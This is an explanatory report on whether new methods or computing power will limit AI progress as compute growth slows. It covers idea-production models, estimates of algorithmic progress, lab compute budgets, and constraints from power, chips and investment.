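# Will ideas become the binding constraint on AI progress as compute growth slows?

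## What does it mean for compute or ideas to be the binding constraint?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved because developers have used more computing power and have found methods that get more out of the same amount. Economists treat both as inputs and ask which one limits output. The answer for AI may change within a few years, because shortages of electricity, chips or money could slow the growth of computing power, and AI systems that do research could make new methods much easier to find.

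An input is the binding constraint when a little more of it would speed progress up the most and adding other inputs would help little. People also call ideas "the constraint" when they mean that ideas supply most of the progress, which can be true even when ideas are not the binding constraint.

### The inputs

"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI systems. They usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip. Training compute is used for the final run that produces a released model, and experiment compute is used for trying out methods beforehand. The rest is inference compute, which runs finished models for customers or the company's own staff.

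AI companies appear to spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs took only 9.6% of the $5 billion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their compute bills. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably lower than their share of the spending. The OpenAI figures also rely partly on investor documents from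 September 2024, which projected the last quarter of the year. OpenAI has grown since then, and Epoch AI puts its compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

Cognitive labour is the thinking and engineering that go into research. Until recently people did all of it, but AI systems running on inference compute can now do some. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore measure cognitive labour by adding the number of human researchers to the number of AI copies that the available inference compute can run. Laboratories must choose between using chips for this labour and using them for experiments, and they seem to be shifting compute towards labour. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research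 compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months.

This double role causes much confusion in forecasts that hold "compute" fixed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, Tadepalli (2026) uses "compute" to mean only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and he warns that his model therefore leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments.

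The remaining input is data, meaning the text, images and practice tasks a model learns from. The line between data and ideas is blurry, since adding more text counts as data but a better way of filtering it counts as an idea.

### What counts as an idea

In this report, an idea is a reusable improvement in method that yields more capability from the same compute. It may concern the model's architecture, the training recipe, the data or the use of the hardware. Buying a bigger cluster or training a larger model with the old recipe does not count as an idea.

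The balance between model size and training data is a good example. A language model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are fragments of text. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between training a large model on little text and a small one on a lot. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with four times the compute should double both. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* uses this result to project how much data future models will need. Anyone who had read the Hoffmann paper could correct the balance without new chips, and one company's use of the rule didn't prevent another from using it. Economists call such a good non-rival.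 Chips are rival, because while one job is using a chip, other jobs can't use that time.

Ideas differ enormously in how much they speed up training. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better methods together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Achieving the same reduction would take about 650 successive cuts of 1%.

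A is this accumulated efficiency of methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 700-fold, A has risen 700-fold. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which A grows each year, about 2.5 in the GPT-2 case. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by A, so a laboratory can double it by doubling either its chips or the efficiency of its methods. Multiplying them is a simplification because it assumes that an idea helps by the same factor in a small run as in a huge one. But Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others that finds much of the measured progress has come from methods that help mainly at large scale.

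### How research effort turns into ideas

The standard equation for the production of ideas comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A. A value of 0.7 a year means methods roughly double in efficiency every year. On the right, R is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that converts units of effort into units of growth.

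The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for duplicated work. Doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ = 0.5, because teams working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) describes how past success affects future research. When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find and growth slows as A rises. Each idea can be found only once, and people tend to find the easy ones early. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains that the field has already used up include balancing model size and data, and removing duplicated text from web data.

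Suppose that λ and β both equal 1 and that research effort stays constant. A then rises by the same absolute amount each year, say from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. Methods improve by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and about 33% in the third, so progress keeps slowing but never stops. To keep A doubling every year, the laboratory would also have to double its research effort every year. More generally, the steady growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of R.

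A lot of evidence from other fields points to a β above zero. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared research effort with results in computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. Doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, while growth per unit of effort fell 41-fold. However, they measure ideas as proportional gains, and concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title. In the example above, researchers add as much to A in the third year as in the first, but that amount is a smaller percentage of A.

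The equation is hard to test. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research effort improves the fit to the data much over a model in which effort has no effect. They also describe a measurement problem that matters a great deal for AI. An economist who counts only the people working on software may miss that growing compute for experiments also drove the progress. R should therefore include at least researchers and experimental compute.

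### Combining compute and labour

Let K be experiment compute and L cognitive labour, each measured as a multiple of its level at some starting date. Whitfill and Wu combine them with a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Doubling both inputs doubles R. The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at the starting date. The elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) measures how easily one input can replace the other. ρ (rho) is σ rewritten in a form that makes the algebra simpler.

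If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research effort. At σ = 0, research effort equals whichever input is smaller, as with left shoes and right shoes. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form for research across the economy, where one input is cognitive labour and the other is physical labour and equipment combined. It gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 because labour makes up about 70% of research spending.

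Researchers disagree about which case fits AI research. More thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, since a good researcher picks the promising ones and designs small tests that settle a question with little compute. But thinking can't replace eventually testing a method at scale. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1.

### Share of progress and marginal value

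Effective compute is the product of training compute and the efficiency of methods, so the growth of the two adds up on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve threefold a year and training compute grows fourfold, to use round numbers, effective compute grows twelvefold and ideas account for 44% of the growth. If compute then stops growing and methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, ideas account for all of the growth. Their share has more than doubled, even though effective compute is growing much more slowly and ideas are arriving more slowly too.

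An input's marginal value is how much R would rise with a little more of that input. A convenient measure is the percentage by which R rises when the input rises by 1% and the other input stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's contribution to the growth of R is this measure multiplied by the input's own growth rate. An input that has stopped growing therefore contributes nothing to the growth of R, even if a laboratory badly wants more of it.

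They also show how to estimate marginal values from a budget. A laboratory that spends well shifts money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each one buys the same research effort. Each input's share of spending then equals its marginal value. If experiment compute takes 60% of the research budget, 1% more of it should raise R by 0.6%. If a laboratory spends badly, the shares reflect only what its managers believe the marginal values to be. Outsiders also cannot fill in the whole budget. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what laboratories spend on inference for research.

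If σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, then ρ = −1. If K and L both start at 1, research effort is initially 1 and the two inputs have equal marginal value.

| Experiment compute K | Cognitive labour L | Research effort R | Gain in R from 1% more compute | Gain in R from 1% more labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.09% | 0.91% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.82 | 0.91% | 0.09% |

Ten times the compute raises research effort only to about 1.8, and labour's share of the marginal value rises from 50% to about 91%. Even unlimited compute would not raise research effort above 2. Cognitive labour is the binding constraint here, because researchers are fully occupied while chips sit idle for lack of anything worth running.

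The bottom row of the table is closer to what many forecasters have in mind for the end of the decade. In that row, compute has stopped growing and AI systems have multiplied cognitive labour tenfold. All further progress comes from ideas, since nothing else is growing, but compute is the binding constraint. It now has 91% of the marginal value, and an extra unit of experiment compute adds about 3.3 times as much research effort as it did at the start. Each extra FLOP of training compute also becomes more valuable as methods improve, because A multiplies training compute.

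The marginal values depend on the ratio of labour to compute, so a halt in compute growth does not produce this result by itself. If labour also stopped growing, the marginal values would stay at 50% each. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, doubling the labour per unit of compute makes the marginal value of compute twice that of labour.

The effect of adding labour depends heavily on σ. With σ = 2, a tenfold rise in labour at constant compute raises R to 4.3, and labour ends up with 76% of the marginal value, so it is the input most worth adding to even though it has become plentiful. Labour and compute are complements whenever σ is below 1, but the limit on research effort varies widely within that range. At σ = 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through ρ = −0.2, which corresponds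 to a σ of about 0.83. The ceiling there is about 30 times the current pace, which would fit decades of work at the old pace into a single year.

The choice of γ is as questionable as the choice of σ. Setting γ at 0.5 assumes that laboratories today are about equally short of compute and labour. If compute were already the more limiting input, with γ = 0.9 and σ still at 0.5, unlimited labour would raise R by only 11%, while unlimited compute would raise it tenfold.

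### Replaceability

Counterfactual delay is how much later a result would have appeared if its author had not produced it. The shorter the delay, the more replaceable the contribution. A contribution is fully replaceable if someone else would have produced the same result at the same time.

The notion matters most to people who work on AI safety and worry about capability spillover, the part of a safety result that also makes AI systems more capable. Suppose that a team studying how to monitor models during training finds a trick that raises A by 5%, and publishes it. If another laboratory would have found the trick three months later, the field gains 5% more effective compute for three months, plus whatever others built on the trick in the meantime. If nobody would have found it for four years, the acceleration lasts sixteen times as long. The team can't observe how long others would have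 taken, so it has to estimate the delay from what it knows about their research.

When experiment compute is scarce, laboratories have more proposals than they can test, so a paper that only suggests an idea may change little. A paper that reports the result of a test that needs a lot of compute is more useful, because its readers don't have to run the test themselves. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders and skip much of the compute-intensive experimentation, though their own figures support this only weakly. MiniMax uses a larger share of its research compute for final runs than OpenAI does, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share is barely larger than OpenAI's. When cognitive labour is scarce instead, the suggestion itself is valuable, because laboratories already have the chips to test it.

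Whether compute or ideas are scarcer today does not by itself determine how long rivals would have taken to find the result of a paper published today. They would have searched over the following months or years, with whatever compute and AI help was available by then. A team that expects its result to stay two years ahead of the field is implicitly forecasting research conditions two years from now.

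## How much of recent AI progress came from compute and how much from ideas?

Growth in compute is easier to measure than improvement in methods. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Total growth over that period is roughly 10,000-fold.

Progress in methods is harder to measure. Comparing today's methods directly with those of 2020 would require spending a frontier budget to train a model with 2020 methods, and nobody does that. Researchers instead infer the efficiency of methods from the models that companies did train. Their central estimates of the improvement range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

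### Estimates at the frontier

The best-known figure, about threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training text and error in predicting the next word of standard test texts. They began with a formula from the Hoffmann paper for how the error L falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow:

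L = E + u/N^p + v/D^q

E is the error that would remain even with unlimited resources, and u, v, p and q are constants. Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so the formula treats a newer model as if it were larger and trained on more text than it actually was. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so efficiency grows at the sum of the two rates. The compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7-fold a year, which most people round to three.

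This figure ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and reason. It also rests on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the statistics can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

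Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and broader tests. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with unchanged methods would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as much compute to match one year's gain.

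The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold progress a year, compared with fivefold from the first Llama family and twentyfold from Llama 3.1. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. A low k means extra compute adds little capability, so more of the observed improvement counts as progress in methods. Ho and his co-authors distrust the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it.

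### Catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimates instead measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Aaron Scher examined this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks and divided it into levels five points apart. At each level, he picked the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in required training compute a year. The mean, using weights he chose himself, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

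The slope varies widely between levels, from 30,000-fold a year at 45 points to twofold at 50. The line at 45 points starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained on a huge amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Scher concedes that the field did not become ten times more efficient in that week. But when he removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, the mean fell only to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. A simple comparison also supports rapid catch-up. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B outperformed the company's older Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months, with about a tenth of the training compute. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

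Unlike leaders, followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but the developer of the strongest model has no better model to learn from. Ho and his co-authors therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher included them, which makes sense for his question, since followers will keep using whatever models exist.

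Sixtyfold progress a year would also be hard to reconcile with how fast frontier capability has risen. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, it would multiply effective compute 300-fold a year. With a k of 0.168, frontier capability would then rise by about 0.96 units a year, but Ho and colleagues measured 0.55.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also distinguishes between leading and following. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew close to 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, shared methods account for about 19% of the combined gain. That figure excludes individual developers' proprietary techniques, which are also ideas and produce differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for a given capability. The paper concludes that these techniques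 matter more for fitting capabilities into smaller, cheaper models than for holding a large lead at the frontier.

### What the estimates count as method

Epoch AI's essay gives a personal best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The essay also raises the question of whether methods could have improved that fast. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3's recipe about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

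Better data could explain much of the gap, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages, but they now filter and rewrite text, generate more of it with other models, and pay experts to write exercises. Ho and colleagues conceded in 2024 that their method could not separate the effect of better data from the effect of using the same data better.

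Exercises that experts write for one skill are more like a purchase than a reusable idea, because the next skill needs a new set. If such purchases account for much of the measured gain, the estimates overstate how much came from ideas. Millidge thinks covering every skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, so he now expects human-level AI slightly later than he did before. He also sees signs that algorithms themselves have begun to contribute more, for instance by getting trial-and-error training to work.

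Gains from using more compute to answer questions can also be mistaken for gains from better methods. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. The later period includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Learning how to train them was an advance in method, but they also use more compute per answer, and none of the estimates based on training compute accounts for that extra compute.

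*The Price of Progress* (2025) includes this cost. It tracks the price of running a whole benchmark, including long answers, and finds that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, it looks only at open models, where competition keeps profit margins from distorting prices, and divides by the fall in hardware prices. That leaves about threefold a year. This agrees with the 2024 estimate partly by coincidence, because it measures the cost of running models, while the 2024 estimate measures the compute needed to train them. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

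*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the measured gain depends on scale, so some of it may come from the growth of training compute.

### From rates to shares

If methods improve by a factor a each year and compute grows by a factor c, the share of progress that comes from ideas is

ln a / (ln a + ln c)

With threefold progress in methods and fivefold growth in compute, this gives 1.10 / (1.10 + 1.61), or 41%.

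| Estimate | What it measures | Methods, per year | Effective compute, per year | Share from ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 15× | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models | 6× | 30× | 53% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 50× | 59% |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up | 16× | 80× | 63% |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Catch-up | 60× | 300× | 72% |

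The estimates for methods differ by a factor of 20, but because the shares are calculated from logarithms, the share attributed to methods only rises from 41% to 72%. Uncertainty about compute matters even less. With a threefold gain from methods, their share is 44% if compute grows fourfold and 38% if it grows sixfold. The last two rows combine the catch-up rate of followers with the compute growth of leaders, so they don't describe any actual developer.

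Methods plausibly account for around half of recent progress at the frontier, though the uncertainty is wide in both directions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold for methods, which corresponds to a share of 30% to 53%. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year. It attributes a factor of 1.5 to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to rising investment, which leaves a factor of about 2.7 for methods, or a share of 43%.

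The longer record is similar. Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023, physical compute grew about a million-fold and better methods multiplied its effect by another 22,000. On a log scale, that credits ideas with 42% of the growth in effective compute. Their second calculation, which divides up the fall in prediction error instead, credits them with only 5% to 40%. They add that no pair of models in their data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold, so the total is an extrapolation.

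These shares don't show which input has the higher marginal value. One per cent more training compute and one per cent better methods each raise effective compute by one per cent, however much either contributed in the past. The comparison therefore depends on how hard each extra one per cent is to get. For methods, that depends on researchers and experiment compute, both of which have grown quickly. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the headcount of AI laboratories has risen by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared. Because researchers and experiment compute grew at the same time, the trend in methods can't show which of them the laboratories needed more. The "ideas" share also includes a good deal of compute, which was used for the experiments behind the ideas.

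### Where the laboratories' compute goes

According to Epoch AI's figures, about two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to experiments and other development work, roughly a quarter to serving users and 7% to final training runs.

These proportions are rough. Press reports put research compute at $1 billion, a cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the figure. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, it could only estimate that training used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips and took between 90 and 165 days. The serving figure leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

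The two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied spent far less on R&D compute, $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax. An unusually high share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending, 22.6%, went to final runs, largely because of its video generators. Without the video generators, the share drops to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu regard 12% as a lower bound because they could not remove the video experiments from the total.

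The fivefold trend in training compute therefore covers only a small part of what laboratories spend on development, and the rest need not follow the same trend. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5, released in 2025, than for that of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that over the same period, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion a year. The usual accounting attributes all of GPT-5's improvement to ideas because the final run shrank, but OpenAI bought far more compute to find and test those ideas.

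### Shortages in 2026

In a January 2026 interview with Semafor, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, described compute as scarce (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He said memory chips were the current bottleneck and expected it to be "something else tomorrow". He also said that with AI now a commercial product, "you've also got to balance serving with training". His account fits Epoch AI's reports that Anthropic has sought more compute to meet demand for its models, and that both Anthropic and Google rent capacity from SpaceX.

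A company that turns customers away for lack of chips is short of compute for serving them, but not necessarily for research. Its researchers lose compute only if managers move chips from experiments to customers, and Hassabis gave no figures for how often that happens.

He also pointed to a constraint on ideas, which is that companies under commercial pressure now withhold research they would once have published. He thinks this slows the field. Employees of leading laboratories have mostly told Albergotti that it doesn't, because people change employers so often that the research might as well be public. Both views may be partly right, since researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, but only to one new employer at a time.

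## Will compute growth slow before the end of the decade?

Growth in compute will probably slow before 2030, most likely for lack of money. The companies that build data centres can't spend three more years raising their spending as fast as they did in 2026 unless AI brings in far more revenue than it does now. Shortages of power and memory chips could slow growth earlier, though so far they seem mainly to delay projects and raise their cost. Total compute will almost certainly keep rising even if its growth slows.

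### Slower growth still means more compute

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. If they spent $725 billion again in both 2027 and 2028, their total purchases since the start of 2025 would grow by 64% in 2027 and 39% in 2028. Growth would slow, but they would still spend as much on equipment each year as in 2026, and newer chips do more computing per dollar. Their total compute would fall only if they retired old chips faster than they added new ones. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google as giving its servers a useful life of about six years, so most chips from 2026 should still be running in 2030.

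The compute used in the largest training run can grow faster than the world's total AI computing power only if developers train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that frontier training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. It projects that the combined computing power of leading AI chips will grow only 2.3-fold a year.

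Training runs have become about 40% longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. On that trend, they would last a year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Developers have a reason to keep runs much shorter than a year, because a rival that starts later with better methods and chips can still finish first. Epoch AI sees tentative signs that frontier runs have already settled at around two months.

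If training runs stop getting longer, the largest one will need a growing share of the world's chips. That share was about 2.5% when *AI in 2030* appeared in 2025, and it would roughly double every year. In earlier work on power, Epoch AI guessed that the largest developer could devote about 26% of American AI data-centre capacity to a single run. The share would reach that level in 2028 or 2029, after which the largest run could grow no faster than the world's total chip capacity. The limit might arrive sooner, because 26% of American capacity is a smaller share of the world's.

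### Power

The 26% comes from a 2024 study in which Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The study focused on technical limits and largely set aside whether anyone would pay for that growth. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips.

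| Limit | Largest training run it would allow by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (steps that must happen one after another) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips using 27 megawatts of power. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to roughly 200 times Llama 3.1's, or about 6 gigawatts (GW).

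Epoch AI projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, of which other uses would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. A developer with a third of that 30 GW, using 80% of its share for one run, would have about 8 GW spread over many sites. That was only a little more than the 6 GW the run would need, and the estimate of supply ranged from 2 to 45 GW. *AI in 2030* has since estimated that the largest run will need about 10 GW, which is more than the central estimate of supply.

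Developers can close such a gap by paying for new power plants. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Gas or solar plants would take three to five years after the decision to expand, so a developer that wants the extra power in 2030 has to commit by 2027. Buying power from existing plants is quicker, but other customers object. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to cap it at 300, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs.

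Companies are now reserving supplies years ahead. According to Fitzgerald, Google told investors in October 2026 that it had multiyear agreements for equipment, leases and energy, and that its future purchase commitments had reached $924 billion. Power therefore looks more like a source of delay and expense than a fixed limit, at least for companies that can spread a training run over several sites.

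### Chips and memory

Making an AI chip requires advanced packaging, a process that joins a processor to high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and sits right beside the processor. In 2024, Epoch AI identified packaging and memory as the main limits on production. Allowing for planned factories and better hardware, it estimated that developers could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s available for training by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the H100, made one to two million of them in 2024, when it was Nvidia's leading AI chip. The number of physical chips can grow more slowly than the total in H100 equivalents, because one newer chip does the work of several H100s.

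Memory was still a concern in 2026. Hassabis called it the bottleneck in January. In October, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said higher memory and storage costs were one reason the company's spending would accelerate in the first half of 2027 (聯合新聞網, *微軟資本支出低於預期*, 2026). When memory gets more expensive, growth in capital spending overstates growth in compute. If server prices rise by a fifth, the same budget buys 17% fewer servers.

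Manufacturers will build more memory plants only if they expect demand to last. On 15 October 2026, shares in South Korea's two large memory makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, fell sharply, and the country's main stock index lost 7.57%. IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026) attributes the falls to persistent American inflation and doubts about whether AI investment can continue. Such doubts could prolong a shortage by giving manufacturers reason to postpone new plants.

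### Construction time

Larger expansions take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model.

| What the expansion requires | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
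| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These delays matter because investors are likely to pay for one tenfold expansion and see what it earns before they pay for the next. An economic model called GATE implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Epoch AI calls that result dubious. When OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Each expansion takes longer than the one before, so the delays accumulate. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that pace held, its compute would be worth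 a trillion dollars by about 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that slower construction would push the date back roughly five years.

The estimate is for a laboratory's total compute. Epoch AI thought training compute could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if laboratories used a larger share of their chips for training, although that would leave fewer chips for experiments.

Epoch AI also describes ways the delay could be shorter. Better forecasts of what AI will earn would let investors commit before they see the results of the previous stage, and developers can apply for permits before the money arrives. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes about two years. Epoch AI considers it plausible that a tenfold expansion adds only four months.

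Developments in 2026 support part of the argument, that large projects take longer. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had planned, because companies that rent computing capacity to it delivered some late. Meta has committed to lease data centres in Texas and Louisiana, but the leases begin only in 2028 and 2029, according to Fitzgerald.

There is less support for the idea that investors wait for results before funding the next stage. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 is roughly triple the previous year's, so its spending has grown faster than the 2.2-fold trend. Google's purchase commitments are more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. A company that orders equipment several years in advance can start building the next stage before the last one has earned anything, but it also risks larger losses if demand disappoints.

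### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five companies. Some of this spending has little to do with AI chips. Google put about 35% of its infrastructure spending into data centres themselves, and about a third of Amazon's total went outside its cloud business.

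These companies no longer earn enough cash to pay for all of this spending. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of the four companies and Oracle. Their operations brought in $542.9 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, but they spent $556.9 billion on equipment and buildings. Spending exceeded cash for the first time since 2011. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. They have also cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, so further cuts would save little. They will have to fund further growth in spending through higher earnings, borrowing or selling new shares.

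All three are possible. The same five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to issue $85 billion of shares and that Meta is considering issuing $95 billion. But Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in one day after publishing its results. If investors keep reacting like that, raising money will become more expensive.

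Spending can't keep growing at the 2026 rate. The planned $725 billion is 77% more than in 2025, and three more years of 77% growth would bring it to $4 trillion in 2029. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) equated 2.2% of annual US output with about $450 billion, which puts output at roughly $20 trillion. Output has grown since then, and the table uses an assumed $35 trillion for 2029. The last column also uses an assumed 1.3-fold annual improvement in computing power per dollar, the average that *AI in 2030* gives for AI chips.

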